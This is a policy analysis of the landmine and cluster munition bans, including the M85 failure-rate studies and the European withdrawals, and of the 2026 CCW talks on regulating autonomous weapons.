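The 2026 edition of the same report came out on 24 November. According to Global Rift, it lists 94 countries that have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. This destruction is the best evidence that the treaty changed what governments did. The treaty created the duty and the deadline, and few armies would otherwise have destroyed usable weapons on that scale. How much harm this prevented is less clear, because many of those mines might have stayed in storage anyway. Two members still had stocks in 2025, though Greece should have finished in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010.

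Progress on clearing mined land has been slower. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026. In 2014 the members aimed to finish clearance everywhere by 2025, but only five completed the work in the following decade. Landmine Monitor found that, of the 32 members that still had clearance deadlines in 2025, 26 had been working on clearance for 20 years or more. One of its researchers said that 2030 seems to be the new target date, according to UN Peacekeeping.

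Clearance slowed further in 2025. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports from the new edition that 22 members cleared 388.3 square kilometres, 18% less than the year before. MAG, a British demining charity, reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that a separate survey found a much lower total of 163 square kilometres, with 115,000 mines destroyed. The totals differ too much to treat either as exact, but both surveys found a decline.

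The treaty is only partly responsible for clearance. Demining programmes were already running in Afghanistan and Cambodia before 1997, and donors would probably have kept funding some of them without the treaty. The treaty added a legal deadline, regular reporting and a right to ask other members for help. Amended Protocol II has no comparable programme of stock destruction because it permits the stocks.

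### Casualties and wars

The casualty figures are much weaker evidence for either strategy. They are the totals Landmine Monitor first reported for each year, and they include people killed or injured by other explosives left behind by war.

| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,308 |
| 2016 | 8,605 |
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2022 | 4,710 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

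In 1999, when the treaty took effect, the count was about 25 people a day, or some 9,000 a year. It was almost two thirds lower in 2013 but close to the 1999 level again in 2016, so the ban's apparent effect depends on which year is compared with 1999. Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* (2025) gives 165,724 recorded casualties from 1999 to 2024, an average of about 6,400 a year. The 2025 figure is slightly above that average. Recording has also changed over that time, and many casualties go unrecorded.

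Casualties mostly rise and fall with wars. Long conflicts in Angola and Cambodia had ended by 2002, and the later rise came with fighting in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and Ukraine. In 2025, Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). These two countries, neither of which has joined the treaty, account for half of the world total. Myanmar's army and the militias fighting it are laying new mines. Syria's total rose by more than 50%, largely because people returned home after the Assad government fell in late 2024 and set off mines and shells already there.

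Armed groups also make many of the mines, and a treaty between states cannot easily bind them. In 2024 these improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties, more than any other type, while factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540. The treaty's definition covers improvised mines that a victim sets off, but the groups that make them have not signed it. Factory-made mines are closer to what the treaty was meant to stop, but Landmine Monitor found that casualties from them had tripled since 2020 and were at their highest since 2011.

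Simply comparing members with non-members would not show how much the treaty achieved. Countries that expected to need mines were less likely to join, so members would have laid fewer mines than non-members even without a ban. Finland, for example, has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and did not join until 2012.

The treaty does not legally bind non-members, but Global Rift argues that it made anti-personnel mines shameful and that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided them. The American record only partly fits this argument. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so some of its restraint must have had another cause, perhaps the same public campaign that led to the ban. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. By 2025 Landmine Monitor listed 12 producers, all outside the treaty, and only India,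 Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively making or developing the mines.

### The exits

No country had left the treaty until 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December of that year, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia. Finland's government said in a statement on Counter-IED Report that it had assessed its defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment" and remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims.

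They left lawfully. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. The drafters did not want governments to drop the rule just when it began to matter. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not withdraw until the war ended. Instead, in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension. Landmine Monitor calls the step unlawful, and Switzerland announced a formal objection.

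Ukraine was already complying less strictly with the mine ban. Landmine Monitor reports increasing signs that it used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, though the scale is unclear, and that companies and individuals there were making them. In late 2024, the United States sent Ukraine mines that stop working when their batteries run down, but Ukraine had promised never to acquire anti-personnel mines of any kind.

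Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) describes plans for millions of mines in Poland and Finland. Norwegian People's Aid, a demining charity that opposes the exits, says that Poland intends to buy nearly 15 million from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to make one million from 2028, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. If both countries carry out their plans in full, they will make nearly three mines for every ten that the treaty's members have destroyed since the 1990s. Poland has talked of laying mines along its eastern border and perhaps exporting some to Ukraine, according to a Reuters report relayed by Common Dreams.

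### The argument over military need

The governments that left argue that the treaty restricted them but not Russia, which is outside it and has used anti-personnel mines throughout its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that this has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Military analysts cited in The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) thought that Ukrainian mines could help slow Russian advances. Russia's minefields were among the main reasons Ukraine's counter-offensive failed in 2023, which is good evidence that minefields work and makes them clearly useful to a small country that expects to face a larger army at its border.

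Opponents think anti-personnel mines add little military value. Raymond Johansen, who heads Norwegian People's Aid, told the news agency NTB that the mines have very limited value in modern war, hit almost only civilians, and go on killing long after the fighting stops. The new Landmine Monitor reports that civilians make up 84% of casualties. That figure probably overstates the civilian share during battle, because armies at war seldom publish their own losses. It is better evidence for Johansen's claim that mines go on killing after the fighting stops.

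The main question is how much anti-personnel mines add to the weapons the treaty already allows. The Russian minefields of 2023 contained many anti-tank mines, which any treaty member may use. Members may also use artillery, drones and mines that a soldier sets off by hand. These weapons meet much of the same need, but they take more labour or ammunition, and anti-tank mines do not stop infantry. Russia has often attacked in small groups on foot since 2023, which strengthens the case for anti-personnel mines. Neither side of the debate has published a convincing estimate of how many more attackers these mines would stop or how much more ground they would protect, so it is hard to say whether the countries that left the treaty gained much security.

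The harm to civilians is easier to foresee, because the five would be mining their own land, and Ukraine shows how widespread it can be. In February 2026 Ukraine's national demining platform listed about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country, as possibly contaminated by mines and other explosives, according to Global Rift. Campaigners also fear that more countries will leave the ban. Rights groups quoted in Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban* warned of a slippery slope towards accepting the weapon again.

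### Whether the ban failed

Five of the 167 countries that had joined the treaty, or 3%, have left, and 162 remain. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the casualties of 2025. The European withdrawals can have contributed almost nothing to those casualties, since the first took effect four days before the year ended.

The number of exits understates the damage, though, because most members had no plans to use the weapon the treaty forbids. The five that left had more reason than most to want it, and they left within four years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland and Poland both joined in 2012, so the ban bound them for about 13 years, less than a generation, and they felt fairly safe for most of that time. This fits the pattern Scharre and Lamberth found in other weapons controls, where restraint gave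 way as a weapon's military value rose.

Threat does not always drive states out of the treaty. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during an armed conflict. Norway's border with Russia is short and Lebanon's army is weak, so both gave up less than Finland would have by staying, but their cases still count against the idea that a ban lasts only in peacetime.

The ban also slowed the return of mines in the countries that abandoned it. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines and now have to rebuild an industry, so Finland's first new mines are not due until 2028. The six months' notice of withdrawal gave other governments and campaigners time to object. A rule that only required states to keep their stocks in safe condition would have let the same governments mine their borders within days.

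Having left the ban, all five are still bound by the safer-mine rules of Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996. They may lay long-lasting mines if they fence and guard the fields and clear them before leaving. But the protocol lifts those duties if an army loses the area to an enemy attack and can no longer carry them out. A Russian invasion, which is what these countries want the mines for, could therefore suspend the main protection for the civilians who live there.

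## Cluster munitions: a reliability standard or a ban

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Armies use it against targets that are spread out, such as infantry or columns of vehicles. Many submunitions fail to explode, and these duds can kill people who disturb them years later. As with landmines, some governments wanted a safer version of the weapon and others wanted a ban. The case for a safer version rested largely on a failure rate below 1%, and the 2006 war in Lebanon gave researchers a chance to check that figure.

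### What a failure rate leaves on the ground

Cluster munitions harm civilians during an attack, when submunitions explode as intended in places where people live, and afterwards, through duds that failed to explode. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), the 2026 edition of the annual Cluster Munition Monitor, published by an alliance of campaign groups called the Cluster Munition Coalition, found that attacks killed or injured 946 people in 2025 and remnants killed or injured another 117. Casualties from attacks stop when the fighting does, but duds go on injuring people for decades. In Laos, they still kill farmers and children more than 50 years after the American bombing ended.

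Duds are therefore the main source of lasting harm, and a failure rate measures only duds. Perfectly reliable submunitions would have prevented the 117 casualties from remnants but none of the 946 from attacks.

Even a low failure rate can leave many duds, because armies fire submunitions in large numbers. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) gives the full load of one American rocket launcher as 12 rockets with 644 submunitions each, or 7,728 in all.

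| Fired | Submunitions | Duds at 1% | Duds at 10% | Duds at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Israeli M85 artillery shell | 49 | 0 or 1 | 5 | 12 |
| One full rocket launcher | 7,728 | 77 | 773 | 1,932 |
| Israel's attacks on Lebanon, 2006 | about 4 million | 40,000 | 400,000 | 1 million |

The centre that coordinated clearance in southern Lebanon thought 25% was a realistic failure rate for the war as a whole. Most of the submunitions Israel fired were old American types with no back-up fuze.

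### The M85 in Lebanon

In February 2007 Norway opened talks in Oslo on a treaty against cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Several governments, including Britain, wanted to exempt submunitions that destroy themselves if they fail to explode on impact. Some proposals added a maximum failure rate, such as 1%.

The Israeli M85 was the model for this approach. It has an impact fuze and a slow-burning backup charge that should set it off about 15 seconds after it arms, so normally 5 to 7 seconds after it lands. Several manufacturers and governments said tests showed a failure rate below 1%. British commanders assumed a rate of 0.74% when they fired more than 100,000 M85s in Iraq in 2003. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert there remembered finding two to four duds per shell, or 4–8%.

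Norwegian People's Aid, the demining charity, published the first detailed field study in 2007. It was written by Colin King, a former British bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum, chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Grethe Østern, a policy adviser at the charity. Israel had not released its firing records, so they worked out how many M85s had landed at each site by counting shells. Each shell carries 49 submunitions and drops its empty casing and a propulsion unit near the target. Clearance teams searched the surface and the soil for duds, and the researchers compared the number of duds with the number of shells.

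Three sites had enough evidence for a firm figure, and their failure rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. Across these sites, 42 of the 392 submunitions from eight shells were duds. These figures exclude shells that failed to open properly. At one site, three such shells left another 43 duds, and including them would have raised the failure rate there from 12% to 25%.

The sample of eight shells is small and may be biased. Clearance teams knew about these sites because somebody had found duds there, so shells that left none would be missing. But if the true rate were 1%, it would take about 86 shells to produce 42 duds, so nearly 80 others would have had to leave no duds. The researchers also saw too many duds for a 1% rate at the other sites they studied closely. Another charity, MAG, estimated 1.5–3% at one further site after a limited search, so the average across Lebanon may have been below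 10%, but a rate of 1% is very unlikely.

The study's sponsors had an interest in the result. Norwegian People's Aid opposed an exemption, and Norway's foreign ministry, which was leading the talks, paid for the research. But Norway also owned M85s, and the findings reflected badly on its own 2004 policy, which set a 1% failure limit for its submunitions in any terrain or weather.

The M85 was still a clear improvement on the older types. Reducing the failure rate from 25% to 10% removes 60% of the duds, although reducing it to 1% would have removed 96%. King and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from the self-destruct device, because the M85 was also newer and better made.

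### Why the tests were too optimistic

In 2006 the Norwegian army test-fired 9,408 M85 submunitions and found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.1%. The target was flat ground covered in hard gravel, which is ideal for an impact fuze, so the self-destruct device meant to prevent duds was rarely needed. It set off only 26 submunitions and failed in 9 others that had armed. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.4%. The test therefore provided little evidence about how well the device works.

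The device also shares too much with the main fuze to be a good back-up. It can work only after the submunition has armed, and it uses the same detonator. If the stabilising ribbon tears off in flight, or a neighbouring submunition dents the fuze as they leave the shell, neither system works. About half the duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon had armed, so both systems had failed, and the rest had never armed. The self-deactivation that the 1996 landmine protocol required is a more independent back-up.

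Combat adds problems that the test left out, such as soft ground, vegetation, old ammunition and tired gun crews. Few of these were present in Lebanon, where the ground was mostly hard, the ammunition was in good condition, and Israel's professional gunners were firing from their own territory under little pressure. King and colleagues expected worse results elsewhere.

A larger test on the same gravel would have given a more precise figure, but not a more realistic one. Testing in mud, snow or woodland would be more informative, but finding every dud there is slow and dangerous. A treaty with a 1% limit would therefore have depended mostly on governments' and manufacturers' own tests. For the M85, those tests were wrong by a factor of about ten.

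### A ban with a design standard inside it

Negotiators finished the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008, working outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban had done. They did not exempt the M85 or similar weapons. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans members from using, developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions, or helping anybody else do so. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and can ask for more time. They may still take part in military operations with countries outside the treaty that use the weapon.

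The ban also depends on a technical definition. Article 2 leaves out any munition that meets all five of these conditions, which the M85 shell fails:

| Condition for falling outside the ban | M85 shell |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 292 g |
| Each can detect and engage a single target | No |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct device | No, it uses a burning charge |
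| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | No |

According to the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, Pentagon official William Lietzau argued that the convention did not really ban all cluster munitions, citing the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS as weapons it still allows. He was right in the ordinary sense of the term, because the convention forbids weapons that scatter many submunitions over an area but permits those that aim a few at particular targets.

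Two Republican senators, Jon Kyl and Richard Lugar, called the convention's criteria "arbitrary" and "unscientific" and preferred the 1% standard. The choice of ten submunitions and 4 kilograms as thresholds is open to question, and King and colleagues note that firing enough of the permitted weapons for a statistically sound test of their reliability would be prohibitively expensive. But an inspector can count and weigh submunitions, whereas the failure rate in combat is unknown until after a war. Limiting the number of submunitions also reduces the harm if a manufacturer's claims are wrong. At a 10% failure rate, a shell with nine submunitions leaves about one dud, while a rocket with 644 leaves about 64.

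### The protocol that failed in 2011

The largest producers stayed out of the convention but belonged to the CCW, where governments spent four years negotiating a weaker agreement. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011) divided the weapons by age:

- *Made before 1980:* a complete ban on use, stockpiling and transfer.
- *Made since 1980:* a ban on any that failed to meet a technical standard. The standard exempted those with a failure rate below 1%, and also those with a single safeguard such as a self-destruct device.
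- *Delay:* up to twelve years in which states could keep and use the newer munitions that failed the standard, if a senior commander approved.

The M85 would have qualified because it had a self-destruct device, regardless of how often the device worked. A November revision, the CCW Fourth Review Conference's *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011), restricted states' use of the substandard munitions during the delay to defending their own territory or meeting existing security commitments.

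Supporters of the protocol argued mainly that it could cover countries outside the convention, which they said held 85–90% of the world's cluster munitions. The head of the American delegation called it the only chance to bring the major users and producers under binding rules. The United States said that the protocol's ban on old stock would immediately apply to more than 2 million of its munitions, and Russia and Ukraine said that the ban would cover large parts of their stockpiles.

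Human Rights Watch (2011) replied that the 85–90% figure was a guess, since nobody knew how large the Russian and Chinese stocks were. The figure was plausible, though the group was right that it had no documented basis. Docherty (2011), speaking for the group, put the American stock at nearly 730 million submunitions. That total excludes the Russian and Chinese stocks and is still about four times the 179 million submunitions that members of the convention have destroyed since 2008.

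The draft's coverage mattered less than it seemed, however, because states could have kept most of the munitions it covered. Human Rights Watch estimated that two thirds of the stocks outside the convention dated from after 1980. It also argued that the older munitions were near the end of their useful life, so armies would soon have retired them anyway. Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said the draft would in practice allow the use of all but the pre-1980 weapons until 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ICRC chief says proposed cluster bomb pact is weak*.

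Opponents also feared that the protocol would give users legal and political cover. The Arms Control Association's *Cluster Bomb Protocol's Status Uncertain* quotes Alexander Kmentt, Austria's chief disarmament official, as saying that the protocol "(re)legitimizes the use of cluster munitions". The draft would not have changed the duties of countries that had joined the convention, so his objection was mainly about how everyone else would see the weapon. Human Rights Watch added that states had never before adopted a weaker humanitarian rule after a stronger one on the same subject.

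The CCW's consensus rule, which had kept a landmine ban out of that forum, now helped the supporters of prohibition. On 25 November 2011, more than 50 of the 114 parties said there was no consensus, and the protocol failed.

### The American standard

The United States said it would follow its own policy instead. Human Rights Watch had called that policy stricter than the protocol, so the policy's later history gives some indication of what the protocol might have achieved.

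In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 American forces would stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%. A law signed in December 2009 applied the same limit to exports. In November 2017, about a year before the deadline, the Pentagon dropped the deadline and let older munitions stay in service until replacements were available. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* lists at least seven transfers to Ukraine that the Biden administration announced between July 2023 and October 2024, bypassing the export limit. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid used clearance experience to put a realistic failure rate for the submunitions in the transferred shells at 20% or more.

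The policy had allowed ten years to replace the old weapons with safer ones, and the government abandoned the limit when keeping it would have meant giving up weapons it still wanted. A binding treaty would have been harder to abandon than a Pentagon memorandum, but the protocol's twelve-year delay was based on the same hope that replacements would arrive in time.

American policy has since moved further from restraint. In September 2025 Israel agreed to make cluster munitions for the United States under a three-year contract, although it had said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention. Russia cast the only other vote against it, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of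 the new Monitor.

### Which side the later record supports

Supporters of the protocol were right that the worst harm would come from countries the ban did not bind. The new Monitor identifies five governments as recent users (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine), all of them outside the convention. Ukraine had at least 927 of the 1,063 recorded casualties in 2025. MAG (2026) reports that the world total rose by nearly 240% in a year.

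It is much less certain that the protocol would have prevented this. It would have bound only countries that ratified it, and even those could have used newer munitions with a self-destruct device. Ukraine could have used many other munitions to defend its territory, and Russia might have claimed the same right in the regions it says it has annexed. The protocol's best chance of reducing harm was to remove pre-1980 munitions from both armies before the full-scale war began in 2022. How much that would have helped depends on how many such munitions the two armies have fired, which is unclear.

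The opponents' warning about legal cover is hard to test because the protocol never took effect. Use of cluster munitions rose sharply without it, so governments that wanted the weapon evidently did not need a treaty to permit it. Human Rights Watch had also predicted that the stigma of a full ban would restrain countries outside it more than weak rules would. The evidence is mixed. Twenty-five non-members voted for the UN resolution in 2025, and Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) notes that Israel and Cambodia, both non-members, protested when others allegedly used cluster munitions against them. But a protest from the country under attack is weak evidence of stigma, and the Monitor found signs of new production in nine countries.

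The ban has worked much better among its members. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of them since the convention's adoption in 2008, although someone used cluster munitions in Mali, a member, in May 2026. Forty-two members have destroyed all their declared stocks, 1.49 million munitions. These included modern weapons that a reliability standard would probably have spared. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) reports, for instance, that when France signed, it withdrew from service a shell with 63 self-destructing submunitions. As with landmines, some members might never have used their stocks, but destroying the weapons also made it impossible to send them to Ukraine.

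Clearance is slower. Only 11 members have finished, and 11 still have contaminated land. In 2025 members released 114 square kilometres of land, 15% more than the year before, and destroyed almost 65,000 remnants. Cuts in American aid have since reduced clearance capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan.

A planned transfer may soon test whether members comply with the convention. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress that Türkiye would send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions through private companies, including Bulgarian ones. Bulgaria belongs to the convention, which forbids members to transfer the weapon or help others do so.

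### Lithuania and the return of the reliability argument

The convention has 112 members. Only Lithuania has left, giving notice in September 2024 and withdrawing on 6 March 2025. It had already shown some sympathy for a weaker rule in 2011, when it was one of the few members to support a CCW agreement as a further step.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025) cites Lithuania's withdrawal notice as an example of recent claims that "enhanced safety mechanisms" and self-destruct devices now minimise the humanitarian problem of cluster munitions. The charity reissued the M85 study in response, saying that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions. It also argues that cluster munitions are not militarily necessary because guided weapons and modern high-explosive shells can do the same job. The charity campaigns against cluster munitions,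 so its judgement on military need deserves some caution.

A newer design might perform better than the M85, particularly if its back-up worked independently of the main fuze. But the M85 also had failure rates below 1% in tests, and it failed about ten times as often at the sites in Lebanon where researchers could measure it. A government would need similar evidence from combat before relying on a new design, and nobody can collect that evidence until an army has used the weapon.

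## Autonomous weapons: banning some and restricting the rest

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without a person approving that particular attack. A soldier may launch it and set the type of target, but software selects the specific vehicle, building or person to strike. Governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. Many favour a two-tier approach that would combine prohibition and harm reduction in one agreement by banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. States negotiated over landmines and cluster munitions after those weapons had injured civilians for decades, whereas autonomous weapons are only starting to be used in battle.

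### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have argued over single words in the definition of an autonomous weapon, because the definition decides which weapons any rule would cover. The US Defense Department's version covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The chair of the CCW's expert group used a similar definition but required that the weapon be able to "identify, select, and engage" a target (Sari, 2026). The added verb could matter for landmines. Some lawyers count a mine as a crude autonomous weapon because nobody decides whom it kills, but a pressure plate cannot identify anything, so the chair's definition might exclude it.

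A broad definition also covers weapons that few people want to ban. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly, and navies have relied on them since the 1980s. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, October 2025) names the definition and human control as the main areas of disagreement and suggests that the experts might never reach consensus.

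They reached it on 4 September 2026, with a definition based on what a weapon can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the definition applies regardless of the designers' purpose or the weapon's main function. A government therefore cannot exempt an armed drone by calling it a surveillance aircraft. The definition also seems to cover weapons that soldiers normally steer by hand, if they have an automatic mode.

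In den Bosch interprets the definition as covering any weapon that the people planning an attack can give a category of target, such as tanks, and leave to select which objects to attack. He excludes weapons that can attack only a specific group of targets the planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of early action often point to the CCW's own Protocol IV, the ban on blinding laser weapons adopted in October 1995. Several armies had been developing these weapons and a Chinese manufacturer was already offering one for sale, but no army had yet brought them into regular use.

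The protocol bans some laser weapons and restricts the use of other military lasers. It forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other combat functions. Armies may keep using other lasers, such as those that measure distance or guide bombs, but must take all feasible precautions against blinding people. Incidental blindness from a lawful use does not breach the ban. The protocol does not mention developing, making or storing the forbidden weapons, so states may still do all three.

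No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since the ban. That is good news but a weak test of the ban, because armies gave up little. They had other ways to stop an enemy soldier and kept the lasers they valued most.

The protocol shows that a consensus forum can ban a weapon early without banning the technology behind it. It is a poorer guide to how a ban on autonomous weapons would fare. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and a change of software may be enough to turn an anti-tank drone into one that attacks people. Autonomy is also much more valuable to armies than the weapon the protocol banned. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that finds its own target can still attack. A ban would also come after the first use of autonomous weapons.

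### What the experts agreed

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) met formally for 30 days over three years. It was asked to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The elements could therefore become part of a later agreement, but they do not bind any state. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations, and said they should not become the basis for a treaty.

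The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, sets out both tiers in detail. Governments then removed or softened parts of it. The main outside critic was the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty but asked for two important additions.

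| Subject | December 2025 draft | Changes in 2026 | What the ICRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use banned | Ban kept in July | Keep the ban |
| Making, storing or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States to refrain, with small exceptions | Chair removed the paragraph on 3 September | Keep all the July prohibitions |
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | Still none in July | Ban development and use |
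| Types of target | Military objects only | Limit gone by July | Only objects that are military by nature |
| Human control | Required, with a list of measures | Requirement kept, wording changed | Keep the detailed measures |

In den Bosch explained the September deletion at a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without that paragraph, the ban on unlawful autonomous weapons mostly covers their use, whereas the laser protocol also forbids transfers.

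More changes followed before the group adopted its report. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Austria still considered the result a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Which weapons would be banned

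Much of the ban in the December draft repeats existing law, such as the rules against attacking civilians and using indiscriminate weapons. The most important part for autonomy bans using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require.

Before an attack, a commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. With an ordinary shell, the commander knows roughly where it will land and how large the explosion will be. With an autonomous weapon, the commander also has to know what the software will treat as a target in that place and weather, and among those civilians. If nobody knows, the commander cannot make the judgement and so cannot lawfully launch the weapon. The same weapon could therefore be lawful at sea but unlawful in a town.

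The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would be much simpler. It would apply "in all circumstances" to weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The proposal shares the treaty's advantage over a technical standard, because an inspector could tell that a weapon designed to target people is illegal without measuring how well its software works.

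One of the ICRC's reasons is that it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could reliably avoid wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are protected but may look much like soldiers who are still fighting. It also expects that police forces would start using such weapons, and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. The ICRC objects on moral grounds too. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong in itself, and that better technology cannot fix this.

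If software eventually recognised surrender better than frightened young soldiers do, the practical argument would be much weaker, but the moral one would still apply. A government that accepts only the practical argument might then prefer a performance standard to a ban. It would need a way to test weapons against that standard in realistic conditions, which proved very difficult even for the much simpler fuze of the M85.

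### Which limits would govern the rest

Autonomous weapons outside the banned tier would stay lawful, but armies would have to control how they use them. The measures in the December draft limit how much can go wrong when the software makes a mistake:

- *Targets.* Armies would restrict attacks to military objects. The ICRC wants a tighter rule that allows only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but may be full of civilians again when the weapon strikes. A tank remains a tank.
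- *Time, place and number.* Commanders would limit how long the weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it can make by itself.
- *Fixed instructions.* The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, for instance by learning during the flight, without human intervention.
- *A way to stop it.* People would be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it would have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

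All of this comes under a general requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase is a compromise. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and Türkiye insisted that it does not mean constant direct control. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter but is also vague. The requirement adds little if each government decides for itself what is appropriate, which makes the specific measures important.

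The draft also calls for legal reviews, training and tests that include realistic simulations. The ICRC stressed testing in realistic and variable environments. The M85 looked reliable in the Norwegian army's trials on hard gravel. A vehicle-recognition system tested only in clear weather, with the vehicles in the open, could look just as reliable and then fail when they are in smoke or under trees.

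### One drone under both tiers

A loitering drone circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an army has one that can recognise people and several types of vehicle. Even if an operator watches the video and picks each target, the drone counts as autonomous under the September definition, because it is capable of choosing targets from a category by itself.

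Now suppose the operator switches to the automatic mode. The table applies the December measures and the ICRC's additions to five missions.

| Mission | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack air-defence radars in a thinly populated area for 30 minutes | Probably lawful, if tests show that the software recognises the radars reliably |
| Attack trucks that might be carrying ammunition | Open to doubt under the draft; barred by the ICRC's limit on targets |
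| Attack anybody carrying a rifle | Lawful under the draft if the effects are predictable enough; banned by the ICRC's rule |
| Attack any vehicle the software considers hostile, in a city it was never tested in | Banned, because nobody can anticipate the effects |
| Attack radars, but learn new types of target during the flight | Barred unless a human approves the change |

The limits on time and area can matter as much as the quality of the software. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, a drone that sees 50 civilian vehicles while covering 10 square kilometres for half an hour has about a 5% chance of making at least one mistake (1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>). With similar traffic, the same drone covering 200 square kilometres for six hours would see about 12,000 civilian vehicles (50 × 20 × 12) and mistake about 12 of them for military ones. The drone can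 attack only once, so unless a real target appeared early, it would probably hit a civilian vehicle.

These numbers are invented, and real mistakes would cluster, since software that misreads one van will misread others of the same model. But the example shows why an error rate alone is a poor measure of harm, as a failure rate was for cluster munitions. It also shows a weakness of the draft, which has commanders limit time and area but sets no maximum for either.

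### What governments want

Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Panama and New Zealand led the campaign for a binding agreement in 2026. Austria argued that without one, each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. These states also believe that existing law leaves a gap in accountability, since it places duties on people and states but not on machines. If a drone hits a bus because of an unforeseen software failure, prosecutors may struggle to prove that the commander intended the attack or even acted recklessly. A treaty could make the commander responsible for testing the weapon and limiting its use.

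American governments have preferred voluntary norms and argued that existing law is sufficient. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States also argued that autonomy can protect civilians. It said that software can guide a weapon more precisely, warn commanders that civilians are nearby and make a munition destroy itself if it misses, and that a robot can hold its fire where a soldier might shoot in self-defence.

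This is a good argument against banning all autonomy in weapons, but the two-tier approach would not do that, and most of the American examples could stay lawful under it. The argument is weaker against a ban on targeting people, because a drone that strikes within a metre of its aim point will still kill the wrong person if its software has misidentified the target.

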